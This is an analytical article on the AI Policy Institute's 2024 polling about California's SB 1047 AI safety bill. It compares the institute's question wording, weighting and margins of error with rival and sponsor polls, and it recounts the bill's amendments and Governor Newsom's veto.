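# AI Policy Institute polls in 2024: SB 1047, open-source AI and elections

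## The AI Policy Institute, its polling method and the California bill

The AI Policy Institute (AIPI) is a US think tank that uses opinion polls to press for regulation of artificial intelligence. In 2024 it polled Californians several times on Senate Bill 1047 (SB 1047), a state bill that would have placed safety duties on developers of the largest AI models. It also polled voters nationally on elections, federal AI rules, deepfakes (realistic fake video, audio or images of a person, made with AI) and open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. The California legislature passed SB 1047 in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September.

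AIPI presented its California poll results as a public mandate for SB 1047, but critics of the bill disputed the wording of the questions. Assessing the dispute requires some background on AIPI's purpose, its polling method and the bill's contents.

### Origins, aims and money

Daniel Colson, who had earlier co-founded the financial technology company Reserve, launched AIPI in August 2023 with a national poll. The polling company YouGov surveyed 1,001 voters online from 18 to 21 July. According to AIPI's *Poll Shows Overwhelming Concern About Risks From AI as New Institute Launches*, 72% preferred to slow down the development of AI and 8% preferred to speed it up. AIPI also announced that voters backed a federal AI regulator by more than three to one. That ratio leaves out unsure respondents, who are often a large group in polls on AI policy. The Hill's *Majority of Americans are concerned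 about rapidly developing AI* reported that 56% were in favour, 14% were against and 30% were unsure.

AIPI was open about why it polls. In its launch release, it wrote that the AI field lacked an organisation "to both gauge and shape public opinion", and that it would "pressure lawmakers to take action". It described its core mission as showing that the public has valid concerns about AI and wants regulation, a conclusion it held before conducting each new survey. It also planned to use polling to establish itself with lawmakers as an expert on AI safety. AIPI's *New Poll*, the July 2024 press release on SB 1047, ends with the same mission text.

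Slingshot, the publicity firm that ran the launch, described its work in *The Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute*, a case study for prospective clients. The firm said it offered AIPI's polls to reporters as exclusives, and it credited the coverage with creating a "permission structure" for policymakers to push for regulation. More recently, AIPI has called itself an independent research organisation. Colson separately founded and runs the AI Policy Network, a lobbying non-profit.

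Advocacy gives a pollster a reason to choose some questions over others and to put the most favourable answers in the headline. That doesn't make the percentages false, but the exact wording matters more here than it would with a disinterested sponsor.

A few months after its launch, AIPI ran its first California poll with Encode Justice, a youth organisation that campaigns on AI policy. They surveyed 1,105 Californians on 25 and 26 October 2023 about SB 294, a statement of legislative intent that State Senator Scott Wiener of San Francisco had introduced that September and that became the forerunner of SB 1047. *Poll Finds Majority of Californians Back Safeguards on AI Usage*, which AIPI published in November, reports that 74% of respondents agreed that companies should have to test and certify powerful AI models, while 7% disagreed. Agreement was 76% among both Democrats and Republicans.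 Respondents also favoured making companies liable for harm from their technology, by 63% to 14%.

In that release, AIPI reported that preventing catastrophic outcomes was "a top priority" for 71% of Californians. According to a note at the end, the poll used MaxDiff, a method in which respondents see policy goals two at a time and pick the one they prefer. The 71% is therefore the share of match-ups that this goal won, not the share of people who put it at the top of their list. A goal of average appeal would win about half of its match-ups.

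AIPI's main backer on the public record is Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, who gives through the Survival and Flourishing Fund. The fund lists two Tallinn grants to AIPI in 2024, of $300,000 and $142,000, and one of $1,635,000 in 2025, all for general support. The fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) shows that the main panel of advisers recommended nothing for AIPI and that the whole $142,000 came from a separate "Freedom Track" with three advisers.

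Tallinn's 2024 grants also included about $2.6 million for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund and $50,000 for Encode Justice. Both were sponsors of SB 1047. In California, a bill's sponsors are outside groups that formally back it and work for its passage. Tallinn therefore funded the pollster and two of the bill's sponsors in the same year. The grants were not for particular polls, and nothing in the grant lists suggests that Tallinn had a say in the questions. Polling remains central to AIPI's fundraising. In *Support the AI Policy Institute for AGI preparedness polling and education*, a Manifund appeal for its 2026 budget of $3.87 million, AIPI told donors that it delivers its survey data directly to senior policymakers in both parties.

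### How AIPI made its polls

AIPI's July 2024 survey on SB 1047 is typical of its polls. AIPI collected 1,000 responses on 9 July from online panels, which are pools of people who take surveys over the web, usually volunteers rather than a random sample of the population. It then weighted the answers by education, gender, race, "survey engagement" and the 2020 election result. It published the toplines (the overall results and the wording of each question) as *SB 1047 Survey* (2024). The September poll surveyed 1,018 likely voters over two days and used the same five weighting variables, according to AIPI's *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll* (2024).

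Weighting means counting some people's answers more than others'. If graduates make up a larger share of the sample than of the electorate, the pollster counts each graduate as less than one person and each non-graduate as more than one, so that the proportions match. Weighting to the 2020 result does the same for past votes, so if the sample has a larger share of Biden voters than California did, each of their answers counts for less.

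AIPI did not define "survey engagement" in the July toplines. It probably refers to attention checks, which are questions that catch people who click through without reading, because a later AIPI poll, *AI Crosstabs* (2026), weights respondents by whether they passed them. Unlike the other adjustments, this one requires the pollster to decide how much to discount a careless respondent, because official statistics show how many Californians have a degree but not how many are attentive.

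AIPI did not name a polling firm in its July documentation, although YouGov had run AIPI's first survey. It described the sample as "California respondents" in the toplines but as voters in the press release. AIPI broke the results down by age but did not list age among the weights.

AIPI used a two-sided format for its main question on SB 1047. Respondents read a sentence on what the bill would do, then the supporters' case about cyberattacks and biological weapons, then the opponents' case about lost innovation, red tape and companies leaving the state, before giving their view. Few people follow state bills closely, so for many respondents those sentences would have been most of what they knew about the bill, and the answers are best read as reactions to a short briefing. In the same survey, AIPI also asked about eight provisions one by one, without giving arguments.

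### What a margin of 5.2 points means

A margin of error is the range of chance variation that a pollster reports for a sample. For a simple random sample, in which everyone has the same chance of selection, the usual formula at the 95% confidence level is

margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

where n is the number of respondents and p is the share giving an answer. The margin is widest when p is one half. With n = 1,000 it comes to 0.031, or 3.1 percentage points.

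AIPI reported a margin of error of 5.2 points for its July poll of 1,000 people. It did not state a confidence level, but at the customary 95%, a random sample with that margin would have 1.96² × 0.25 / 0.052², or about 355, people. The 1,000 weighted answers therefore give a result about as precise as 355 randomly chosen people would. Statisticians call 355 the effective sample size, and the ratio of 1,000 to 355, about 2.8, the design effect.

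The loss comes from the unequal weights. Suppose that 700 of 1,000 respondents are graduates, in an electorate where only 40% are. The pollster has to weight each graduate at 0.57, so that the 700 count as 400, and each non-graduate at 2, so that the 300 count as 600. Then 60% of the result depends on 300 people, and the weighting doubles the effect of any sampling error among them. The standard approximation for the effective sample size is the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. Here the effective sample is 700, and the margin of error rises from 3.1 to 3.7 points. Weighting on more variables widens the margin further, because someone who belongs to several under-represented groups can end up with a very large weight.

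The same sum for AIPI's other polls shows how much they varied:

| Poll | Respondents | Reported margin (points) | Implied effective sample | Implied design effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National, July 2023 | 1,001 | 3.3 | 882 | 1.1 |
| California, October 2023 | 1,105 | 4.4 | 496 | 2.2 |
| California, July 2024 | 1,000 | 5.2 | 355 | 2.8 |
| California, September 2024 | 1,018 | 3.5 | 784 | 1.3 |

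AIPI has not explained the gap between the July and September margins. Either the July sample looked much less like the electorate and needed heavier correction, or AIPI calculated the two margins differently.

A wide margin of error doesn't necessarily make a poll worse, because it may include an allowance for weighting. Marquette Law School (2024), a university pollster, included a design effect of 1.7 in the margins for a web survey that summer, which would raise the margin for a sample of 1,000 from 3.1 points to about 4. Bold Decision's *August 2024 Statewide Survey Polling Memo SB 1047* (2024), a rival California poll with 1,005 online interviews, gave its margin as 3.09 points, the figure for a simple random sample with no allowance for weighting. The 3.09 and 5.2 figures are therefore different quantities, and comparing them doesn't show that the rival poll was more precise.

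Sampling error is a minor concern for the main July result. AIPI found 59% in support of SB 1047 and 20% opposed, and with an effective sample of 355, the margin of error on that 39-point lead is about 8 points. Sampling error is a bigger concern for small groups. The July crosstabs, which break the results down by group, include a column for people who work in tech, but AIPI (2024) did not report how many there were. If there were 100, and weighting reduced precision as much for them as for the whole sample, the margin of error on their answers would be around 16 points.

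The formula also assumes that chance alone decided who took part, which is not true of online panels. Cerina and Duch (2024), in *The 2024 US Presidential Election PoSSUM Poll*, note that non-response is not random and that this has undermined pollsters' efforts to weight their data. Weighting can correct the balance between graduates and non-graduates, but it cannot correct the error that arises if the graduates who join survey panels think differently about AI from the graduates who do not. A larger sample of the same volunteers would reproduce that error with a smaller reported margin. The margin also does not cover the effect of question wording, which became the main point of dispute over SB 1047.

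### What SB 1047 would have done

Wiener introduced SB 1047, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, on 7 February 2024. It applied to models that cost more than $100 million and took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train, and to versions of those models adapted at a cost of more than $10 million. It covered developers based anywhere, provided they did business in California. The bill was meant to prevent "critical harms", such as the creation of chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, or cyberattacks on infrastructure that cause mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage.

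*All Eyes on Sacramento* (Kohler, 2024) describes the duties in the bill's final text. Developers would have had to take reasonable care to avoid causing or enabling a critical harm. They would also have had to write a safety and security protocol, review it every year and publish a redacted version, and be able to fully shut down any model under their control. Before using or releasing a model, they would have had to assess whether it could cause critical harm, and an outside auditor would have checked their compliance each year. The bill would also have protected whistleblowers, required companies to report safety incidents, required operators of large computing clusters to know their customers, and provided for a public computing cluster for research. The state Attorney General would have enforced it by seeking damages, court orders and, in limited circumstances, civil penalties.

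The Senate first passed the bill on 21 May by 32 votes to 1. On 15 August Wiener amended it heavily after objections from industry. The amendments removed a proposed regulator, the Frontier Model Division, and criminal penalties for perjury. They also replaced a duty of "reasonable assurance" with the weaker "reasonable care". The Assembly approved the new version on 28 August by 48 to 16, and the Senate agreed to it the next day by 30 to 9. Newsom vetoed it a month later, objecting mainly that it singled out models by their size rather than by the risks of their use.

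Elon Musk and the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton supported the bill, and the AI company Anthropic gave it measured support after the amendments. Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed it, as did the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li and prominent California Democrats in Congress, including Nancy Pelosi and Zoe Lofgren.

AIPI's July poll predates the text that the legislature sent to Newsom. AIPI asked respondents about eight provisions, including the Frontier Model Division, which was no longer in the bill five weeks later.

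## AIPI's three California polls before the legislature's vote

AIPI polled Californians on SB 1047 three times before the legislature's final votes on 28 and 29 August 2024. It found 59% support in July, 65% in early August and 70% in a third poll later that month. Much of the increase from July to early August came from fewer people saying they were unsure.

### July: 59% support

AIPI surveyed 1,000 people on 9 July. In its main question, AIPI described SB 1047 as a law that would require developers of advanced AI to conduct safety tests and make them liable if their models caused catastrophic harm "and they did not take appropriate precautions". After reading the cases for and against, 59% of respondents supported the bill, 20% opposed it and 22% were not sure.

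The wording presented both sides' arguments, but it had flaws that could have biased answers in either direction. Few people would object to penalties for companies that skip appropriate precautions. The opponents' case also included an accusation that the bill's supporters were "fear mongering", which may have put some respondents off. But AIPI also included the opponents' worry that the bill would hurt small developers most, without mentioning that it applied only to the most expensive models. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* points out that small startups and academics had no duties under the bill, and respondents who knew that might have given the opponents' case less weight.

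Democrats supported the bill by 71% to 10%, independents by 51% to 24%, and Republicans by 44% to 33%. In its July press release, *California Voters, Including Tech Workers, Strongly Support AI Regulation Bill SB1047*, AIPI wrote that support was "even higher" among Democrats and independents, although independents' 51% was lower than the overall 59%. The release gave no figure for Republican support for the bill, but it reported that 66% of Republicans favoured requiring safety measures and quoted Colson on the support of voters "from across the political spectrum". The missing figure would have backed a milder version of Colson's claim, since more Republicans supported the bill than opposed it.

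The release also highlighted tech workers, 64% of whom supported the bill and 17% of whom opposed it. The Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with large-scale risks from AI, published the crosstabs on its website. They show that only 46% of tech workers wanted their state legislators to vote for the bill, although 64% wanted Newsom to sign it if it passed. AIPI included the second figure in the release but left out the first. Such a wide gap between similar questions suggests that many of these respondents had no settled view, or that a few heavily weighted respondents strongly affected the results.

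AIPI seems to have mixed up some rows when it wrote the release. It reported that 73% of voters and 70% of tech workers backed mandatory testing for catastrophic capabilities, but the toplines and crosstabs show those figures for emergency shutdown, and 67% and 60% for testing. The release also gives tech workers' support for liability as 60%, while the crosstabs show 73%. The errors don't all favour the bill, and none changes the overall findings.

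AIPI also asked about individual provisions without giving arguments, and support ranged from 53% to 74%. The most popular were safety measures to prevent hazardous capabilities (74%), cybersecurity and risk management (73%), and emergency shutdown (73%). Respondents were less sure about the administrative parts of the bill. The Frontier Model Division, the proposed regulator, had 53% support and a public computing platform had 54%, with about a third unsure about each. No more than 13% opposed any provision.

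### How firm the July opinions were

In the same survey, many people who liked the bill were unsure what politicians should do with it. After reading the arguments, 22% were unsure whether they supported SB 1047. When AIPI asked later in the questionnaire whether Newsom should sign or veto the bill, 52% said sign, 14% said veto and 34% were unsure. Asked whether their own representatives should vote for it, 47% said yes, 15% said no and 38% were unsure. Among independents, 48% were unsure and 38% wanted a yes vote.

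Supporters outnumbered opponents by about three to one or more on each of these questions. But support fell from 59% for the bill to 47% for a yes vote, even though respondents had by then read the arguments and considered eight provisions. Many had presumably liked the description of the bill without forming an opinion they would urge on a legislator.

The bill also had limited influence on how respondents said they would vote. If their representative supported SB 1047, 38% said they would be more likely to vote for that person, 16% said they would be more likely to vote against, and 47% said it would make no difference. People are poor at predicting what will sway their vote, so the 38% is probably too high.

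In one July question, AIPI asked whether the bill was too aggressive in regulating AI, just right or not aggressive enough, and did not offer a "not sure" option. "Just right" was chosen by 60%, while 25% said the bill was not aggressive enough and 14% said it was too aggressive. Among Republicans, 53% called it just right and 23% wanted it to be more aggressive, although only 44% had said they supported it. Some people without an opinion probably chose the middle answer because they had to pick something.

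### Early August: the changes Anthropic wanted

By the time of AIPI's second poll, Anthropic had asked for changes to SB 1047. Axios reported in July that the company did not support the bill but had suggested amendments that could change its position. AIPI's August release, *Poll: Californians Support Strong Version of SB1047*, went further, naming Anthropic as an example of major tech companies lobbying against the bill's passage. Opposing a bill as written while offering terms for supporting it can be a way to weaken it, but it is different from trying to defeat it.

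AIPI surveyed 1,000 California voters online on 4 and 5 August, with a reported margin of error of 4.9 points. It found that 65% supported the bill as written and 25% opposed it. This time it published support for all three party groups, which was 72% among Democrats, 62% among independents and 57% among Republicans. It also asked about changes that Anthropic and other critics wanted, and said respondents had heard arguments on both sides.

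| Issue | Keep the bill as it was | Make the change |
|---|---|---|
| Enforcement | 69%: enforce safety standards before any harm | 17%: hold companies liable only after catastrophic harm |
| Whistleblowers | 69%: cover contractors and any safety concern | 17%: cover only direct employees and breaches of the company's safety policy |
| Frontier Model Division | 56%: keep it | 16%: remove it |
| Published safety protocols | 51%: no redactions | 25%: allow redactions |
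| Overall strictness | 55%: good policy as it is | 23%: make it less strict |

The enforcement result is the most lopsided on a central part of the bill, and also the hardest to interpret. AIPI attributed the after-harm approach to Anthropic. The question has an obvious answer when it is framed as a choice between acting before a catastrophe and acting after one. But liability after a disaster can also prevent harm, because a company that expects to pay for a disaster has a reason to avoid it. The dispute was largely about which approach would make developers more careful, and a preference for acting early doesn't show which one would.

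Opinion was less developed on the Frontier Model Division. Respondents favored keeping it over removing it by 56% to 16%, but more than a quarter chose neither, and in July about a third had been unsure whether they wanted it at all. Few of those who did choose can have known much about a state office that did not yet exist.

Colson called the results an "undeniable public mandate" for the version of the bill that "tech companies haven't gotten their hands on". Wiener nevertheless made concessions to critics on 15 August, with amendments that removed the Frontier Model Division. The final text also let developers publish redacted safety protocols. On 21 August Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote to Newsom that the amended bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs". He added that Anthropic was not certain of this and still found some parts concerning or ambiguous, according to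 THE Journal's *Anthropic Offers Cautious Support for New California AI Regulation Legislation* (2024). AIPI's description of Anthropic as an opponent was out of date about two weeks after the poll.

### The third poll: 70% support

In AIPI's third poll, 70% of respondents supported SB 1047, with a margin of error of 4.2 points. AIPI claimed in its headline that seven in ten Californians supported the bill and would blame Newsom for an AI-enabled catastrophe if he vetoed it.

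Sources disagree about when the poll was released. Some give 16 August, the day after Wiener's amendments, but The American Prospect called it "just-released" on 28 August, when the Assembly was voting. Late August is more likely, since a reporter following the bill closely would hardly call a twelve-day-old poll "just-released". If so, the 70% figure came after the bill had lost its proposed regulator, which AIPI had said voters wanted to keep.

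The opening sentence that The American Prospect quotes from the third poll, about safety tests and liability for catastrophic harm, is word for word the one AIPI had used in July. The repeated wording makes the polls easier to compare, but it fits the bill both before and after the amendments. The question therefore can't show whether respondents noticed the amendments, and a higher figure in the third poll is not evidence that voters liked them.

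The blame claim is weaker evidence than the support figure because respondents had to imagine that a catastrophe had already happened, and almost any official who had rejected a safety law would then look bad. Newsom had to consider what voters would think of a veto when no such catastrophe had occurred. In July, nearly half of respondents said a legislator's support for the bill would not change their vote. That finding is more informative about how voters would react to a veto, although it concerned legislators rather than the governor.

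### Did support rise?

When two polls use separate samples, the margin of error for the change between them is larger than the margin for either one. It is the square root of the sum of the two squared margins. For July and early August:

√(5.2² + 4.9²) ≈ 7.1 points

Support rose 6 points between the first two polls and another 5 points by the third. Either gain alone could be due to sampling error; the margin for the second is about 6.5 points. The total gain of 11 points exceeds its margin of about 6.7, so sampling error is unlikely to explain all of it.

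That calculation assumes that AIPI measured the same thing each time. A comparison of the first two polls gives some reason for doubt:

| AIPI result | 9 July | 4–5 August |
|---|---|---|
| Support SB 1047 | 59% | 65% |
| Oppose SB 1047 | 20% | 25% |
| Agree more with supporters' arguments | 57% | 70% |
| Agree more with opponents' arguments | 16% | 16% |
| Support safety measures for advanced AI | 74% | 83% |
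| Support cybersecurity protections | 73% | 83% |
| Support emergency shutdown | 73% | 82% |
| Support liability for catastrophic harm | 70% | 80% |

Support and opposition both rose between the July and early August polls, and the bill's lead barely changed, from 39 points to 40. The share giving neither answer fell from 22% to about 10%, much more than chance would explain. Among people who gave an opinion, support was about 75% in July and 72% in early August, so overall support rose because fewer people were unsure.

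The drop affected more than the question on the bill. For each of the four provisions in the table, support in August was higher than support and opposition combined had been in July, so some of the increase must have come from respondents who would have been unsure in July. Four weeks of news coverage might have helped people make up their minds about SB 1047, but it less convincingly explains a jump of 9 or 10 points on every provision, including uncontroversial ones such as cybersecurity.

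A change in the sample is one possible cause, since panels differ in how readily their members give opinions. Another is a change in the answer options. In July respondents could choose "not sure" on the main question and on each provision. AIPI's August release reports support and opposition without listing the options, so the format may have made "not sure" less prominent. The July question on whether the bill was too aggressive shows how much the answer options can affect the results.

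The increase also varied by party. It was 1 point among Democrats (from 71% to 72%), 11 points among independents and 13 points among Republicans. AIPI did not say how many Republicans it surveyed, but if they made up a quarter of each sample, the margin of error on their change would be about 14 points. The increase among Republicans could therefore reflect a real shift in opinion or a difference in which Republicans took part.

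For the third poll, The American Prospect reported 70% support but not the level of opposition. Support among people with an opinion was higher than in July only if opposition was below about 24%. It could easily have been that low, since the remaining 30% of respondents included both opposed and unsure people. The third poll is therefore the best evidence for a real increase, but the support figure alone doesn't establish one. Support fell to 62% in a September poll that AIPI worded jointly with a critic of the bill, though the change in wording means the two results are only roughly comparable.

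### How supporters used the polls

Supporters of SB 1047 began citing the July poll within two weeks of the fieldwork. The Future of Life Institute's *Poll Shows Broad Popularity of CA SB1047 to Regulate AI* (2024), published on 23 July, announced "broad and overwhelming support" and gave figures for all voters and for tech workers, but not by party. It paired the poll with an open letter in which Wiener answered claims about the bill by two opponents, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and the startup accelerator Y Combinator.

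Anthony Aguirre, the institute's executive director, went further and argued that the results showed how little a "disinformation effort" against the bill had achieved. The poll could not show that, because measuring a campaign's effect requires a comparison over time, or between people who had seen its messages and people who had not, and this was AIPI's first poll on SB 1047. AIPI also gave every respondent a short case for the bill, which a voter who had seen only the opponents' messages would not have had.

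Supporters also used the polls to answer unfavourable results. In the last week of August the California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the bill, promoted a poll showing far lower support, and Politico's California newsletter covered it. The American Prospect countered with AIPI's new figure of 70%, along with its earlier figures of 59% in July and 65% in early August. It called AIPI a "pro-regulation polling shop" and quoted a Democratic strategist with no ties to the bill, who thought AIPI's question was much fairer than the Chamber's but acknowledged that people could argue about which arguments AIPI should have included.

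Individual provisions had even more support. After the veto, an opinion piece in The Guardian said that at least 80% of California voters had supported the core of the bill in an August poll. That matches AIPI's early August results on liability and safety measures. In the same poll, 65% supported the bill itself. That figure is the better guide to opinion on SB 1047, because voters can like a bill's aims and still reject the bill as a way of achieving them.

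The Guardian piece also acknowledged that groups sympathetic to SB 1047 had commissioned or conducted the favourable surveys, and that opponents dismissed the results as biased for that reason. AIPI had already responded to such criticism in September. It cited objections to earlier polling when it introduced a new survey, which Colson had written with Dean Ball, a researcher sceptical of AI regulation.

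## Rival polls, a jointly worded poll and the veto

Between May and September 2024, pollsters found support for SB 1047 ranging from 28% to 78%. Much of the variation came from how they described the bill. The lowest figure came from the California Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby that opposed the bill, and the highest from one of the bill's sponsors.

### The Chamber of Commerce poll

The polling firm Bold Decision interviewed 1,005 likely California voters online for the Chamber from 9 to 12 August. Rosenblatt (2024), a partner at the firm, reported in *California Statewide Survey regarding AI* that 28% supported SB 1047, 46% opposed it and 26% were neutral.

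Before asking about the bill, Bold Decision told respondents that AI could bring California $400 billion in investment and up to 11 million new jobs within five years. The jobs figure is hard to believe for a state of about 39 million people. The firm then asked how important it was for California to lead the AI industry, and 80% said very or somewhat important. So most respondents had just endorsed the industry's growth when they read about a bill that might threaten it.

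The description of the bill began with a new state agency "to determine how AI models can be developed". That was roughly right during the fieldwork, when the bill still included the Frontier Model Division. AEI, a conservative think tank, described the division as a regulator that would set safety standards. Wiener removed it three days after the interviews ended, and a nine-member Board of Frontier Models replaced it, according to Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*. From the New World, a newsletter that opposed the bill, argued that the division had been removed "in name only".

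The next claim, that "small startup companies" might have to pay "tens of millions of dollars in fines", is much harder to defend. The amount was plausible. In the version AEI described, the penalty was 10% of a model's training cost for a first violation and 30% for each later one, which is $10 million and then $30 million for a $100 million model. But a company that can spend $100 million training one model is not a small startup. The sponsors' summary, *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?*, says the bill left out the vast majority of startups. The final text did cover companies that spent more than $10 million adapting a covered model, which could have included some well-funded startups.

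According to the question, companies would face these fines if they failed to carry out "orders from state bureaucrats". The final text would instead have let the Attorney General sue over a developer's conduct, according to The American Prospect. The model must have caused harm or imminently threatened public safety, and the developer must have ignored its own safety plan or fallen short of industry best practice.

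Bold Decision's last claim, which it attributed to "some", was that companies might leave California. Opponents made this argument, and AIPI had included it in its own July question. On 21 August the Chamber promoted a study by the consultancy Encina Advisors, which found, according to CalChamber's *AI Models Bill Will Hurt Economy/Industry, Study Concludes* (2024), that substantial parts of the state's AI industry would close or move out. But the bill covered any developer doing business in California, so a company would have had to give up the California market to avoid it.

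The biggest problem is that Bold Decision told respondents nothing about safety tests, cyberattacks or biological weapons, so they had no way of knowing what the bill was for. Rosenblatt also wrote that likely voters "express great concern" about the bill's effect on innovation and jobs, but that concern was in the text respondents read, and none of the five published questions asked about it.

Wiener called it "the most over the top, manipulative push poll question I've ever seen" and said it described "a made-up bill". Strictly, a push poll is campaigning disguised as a survey. The Chamber's poll had an ordinary sample and published results, so "loaded question" is more accurate. The Democratic strategist whom The American Prospect consulted called the question "really badly biased" and was surprised that it produced only 46% opposition. A Chamber representative replied that the wording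 came directly from the bill and pointed to its text on financial penalties, which accounts for the question's mention of fines but not its mention of small startups.

The poll has some value as a test of the opponents' message. More than half of respondents still did not oppose SB 1047 after reading only the case against it.

### The sponsors' polls

Supporters of the bill also asked one-sided questions. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors, commissioned a survey of 800 likely California voters, conducted from 18 to 22 May. David Binder Research's *California Likely Voter Survey* (2024) reports 77% support for the bill, with 82% among Democrats and 73% among both Republicans and independents.

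Binder's question described a proposal requiring companies to test their most powerful AI systems for safety before release. If the tests showed that a system could cause catastrophic harm, such as shutting down the power grid or creating biological weapons, the company would have to add "reasonable safeguards". Companies that failed to test or add safeguards could be "held accountable" by the Attorney General. This description is closer to the bill than the one in the Chamber's question, but it includes no costs or opposing arguments. Support rose to 82% after Binder gave respondents more information about the bill's core provisions.

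In other respects this was one of the better polls. Binder drew the sample from the voter file, the official list of registered voters, and interviewed people by phone and online in English and Spanish. Sampling this way avoids some of the problems of volunteer panels, but it doesn't make up for the one-sided question.

Economic Security Project Action, which also identified itself as a sponsor of the bill, commissioned YouGov to ask nearly the same question nationally. The group's *Registered Voter Omnibus* (2024) reports that, of 1,136 registered voters interviewed online from 11 to 13 September, 78% supported the bill, 12% opposed it and 10% were not sure. YouGov then asked whether Newsom should sign or reject the bill, without offering "not sure", and 80% chose "sign it".

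Support was 2 points higher and opposition 8 points higher in the question without an unsure option than in the other question, which suggests that most unsure respondents chose "reject it" when they had to pick. When AIPI offered "not sure" on the same choice in July, about a third of Californians chose it.

The sponsor, Economic Security Project Action, put the higher number in the headline of its release, *New YouGov National Poll Shows 80% Support for SB 1047* (2024). It also cited a Latino Community Foundation poll in which 75% of California's Latino voters supported the bill.

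### The poll AIPI wrote with Dean Ball

Dean Ball, Colson's co-author on AIPI's September survey, was a research fellow at George Mason University's Mercatus Center and had been attacking the bill for months. In *The Forces Behind Scott Wiener's Steadfast Defense of SB 1047*, he objected to "unelected bureaucrats" setting vague guidelines and to holding developers liable for crimes that other people commit with their models.

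AIPI surveyed 1,018 likely California voters on 13 and 14 September. The main question covered safety protocols, audits, a new state board and lawsuits by the Attorney General. It then gave the opponents' argument that the bill could concentrate power in the AI industry by harming open-source AI, followed by the supporters' argument about cyberattacks and biological weapons. AIPI reported that 62% supported the bill and 25% opposed it. Support was 68% among Democrats, 58% among independents and 53% among Republicans.

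The lead shrank as respondents heard more:

| What AIPI and Ball asked | Supporters' side | Opponents' side | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support or oppose the bill | 62% | 25% | 37 points |
| Whose arguments they agreed with more | 54% | 28% | 26 points |
| Which side they agreed with, after hearing who was on each | 48% | 33% | 15 points |

A 22-point fall is too large to be sampling error, but the three questions don't measure quite the same thing. For example, a voter can support a bill and still find the other side's arguments better.

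Ball's involvement probably mattered most on the second question. In AIPI's July and early August polls, the supporters' lead on the arguments was at least as large as the bill's lead, but in September it was 11 points smaller. The opponents' arguments now included that legislation should focus on current harms and that long-term risks were a matter for the federal government. Respondents seem to have found these more persuasive than the opposing arguments AIPI had written alone.

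On the third question, the named supporters included Elon Musk, Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, the Los Angeles Times and a large public-service union. The critics included Nancy Pelosi and London Breed, then mayor of San Francisco, along with academic groups, startups and investors. The supporters' lead among Democrats fell from 37 points when respondents heard the arguments to 18 when they heard the names, while among Republicans it fell from 11 points to 9. Pelosi and Breed are Democrats, and Musk had become unpopular with many in their party, so either list could have reduced Democratic support. AIPI's summary doesn't name Google, Meta or OpenAI among the critics. If the question also left them out, that probably helped the opponents, because many voters distrust large technology companies.

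Astral Codex Ten, a blog sympathetic to the bill, presented the wording behind the 62% to 25% result as fair and agreed by both sides. Ball did not cite the poll in *Gavin Newsom Vetos a Controversial AI Safety Bill*, a Lawfare podcast about the veto (Rozenshtein, Frazier and colleagues, 2024). He objected there that nobody knew what "reasonable care" would mean for fast-changing models, which a poll could not settle. In an essay after the veto, which Astral Codex Ten quotes, Ball warned AI safety advocates against joining a broader anti-technology coalition. He conceded that "given public sentiment about AI", such an alliance might be "the path of least resistance". He evidently accepted that voters were wary of AI, but did not see that as a reason to sign the bill.

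### State or federal rules

AIPI and the Chamber got opposite answers on who should regulate AI. In the AIPI and Ball poll, 47% wanted California to take the lead if Congress did not act, while 34% wanted only the federal government to act, to avoid a patchwork of state laws. In the Chamber's poll, 51% said AI policy was best addressed at the federal level and 25% at the state level.

The two results are compatible, because someone can prefer a national law and still want California to act when Congress doesn't. The Chamber asked which level of government was best in principle, immediately after describing SB 1047, while AIPI and Ball asked what to do without federal action. AIPI and Ball's question was more relevant in September 2024, because Congress had passed no comparable law.

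### A university poll

Researchers at the University of Southern California (USC) and two other California universities surveyed 1,685 likely voters about the November election and included a question on SB 1047. *California wants to lead on AI regulation, just not right now* (Korte and Gardiner, 2024) reported the result in Politico on 30 September, the day after the veto. About 57% supported the bill, 15% opposed it and the rest were undecided.

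Politico did not give the wording, but the poll is valuable evidence because the universities, unlike the groups behind the other polls, were not campaigning over the bill. Their result is close to AIPI's July figures of 59% and 20%, and far from the Chamber's 28% and the sponsors' 77% and 78%. About 28% of respondents were undecided, similar to the share undecided in the same survey on a rent control measure on the November ballot.

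| Sponsor and pollster | Dates (2024) | Sample | Arguments given | Support | Oppose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Center for AI Safety Action Fund, David Binder Research | 18–22 May | 800 likely California voters | None; favourable description | 77% | Not reported |
| AIPI | 9 July | 1,000 Californians | Both sides | 59% | 20% |
| AIPI | 4–5 August | 1,000 California voters | Both sides | 65% | 25% |
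| Chamber of Commerce, Bold Decision | 9–12 August | 1,005 likely California voters | Against only | 28% | 46% |
| AIPI | August (third poll) | Californians; number not reported | Both sides | 70% | Not reported |
| Economic Security Project Action, YouGov | 11–13 September | 1,136 registered voters nationally | None; favourable description | 78% | 12% |
| AIPI with Dean Ball | 13–14 September | 1,018 likely California voters | Both sides | 62% | 25% |
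| USC and two other universities | Published 30 September | 1,685 likely California voters | Not reported | About 57% | About 15% |

### Newsom's reasons for the veto

*AI policy flame wars*, an AI Political Pulse newsletter article written before the veto, predicted that the bill's opponents would eventually lose because regulating AI was popular with voters. Newsom vetoed the bill, and his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024) did not mention polls or public opinion.

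Newsom argued that the bill could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous as the large ones it covered. He also objected that the bill did not consider whether a system worked in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or used sensitive data, and so would apply strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system. He wanted rules based on evidence about how AI systems and their capabilities were developing.

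Several of his other statements were close to the supporters' position. He agreed that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting and wrote that a California-only approach "may well be warranted", especially without action by Congress.

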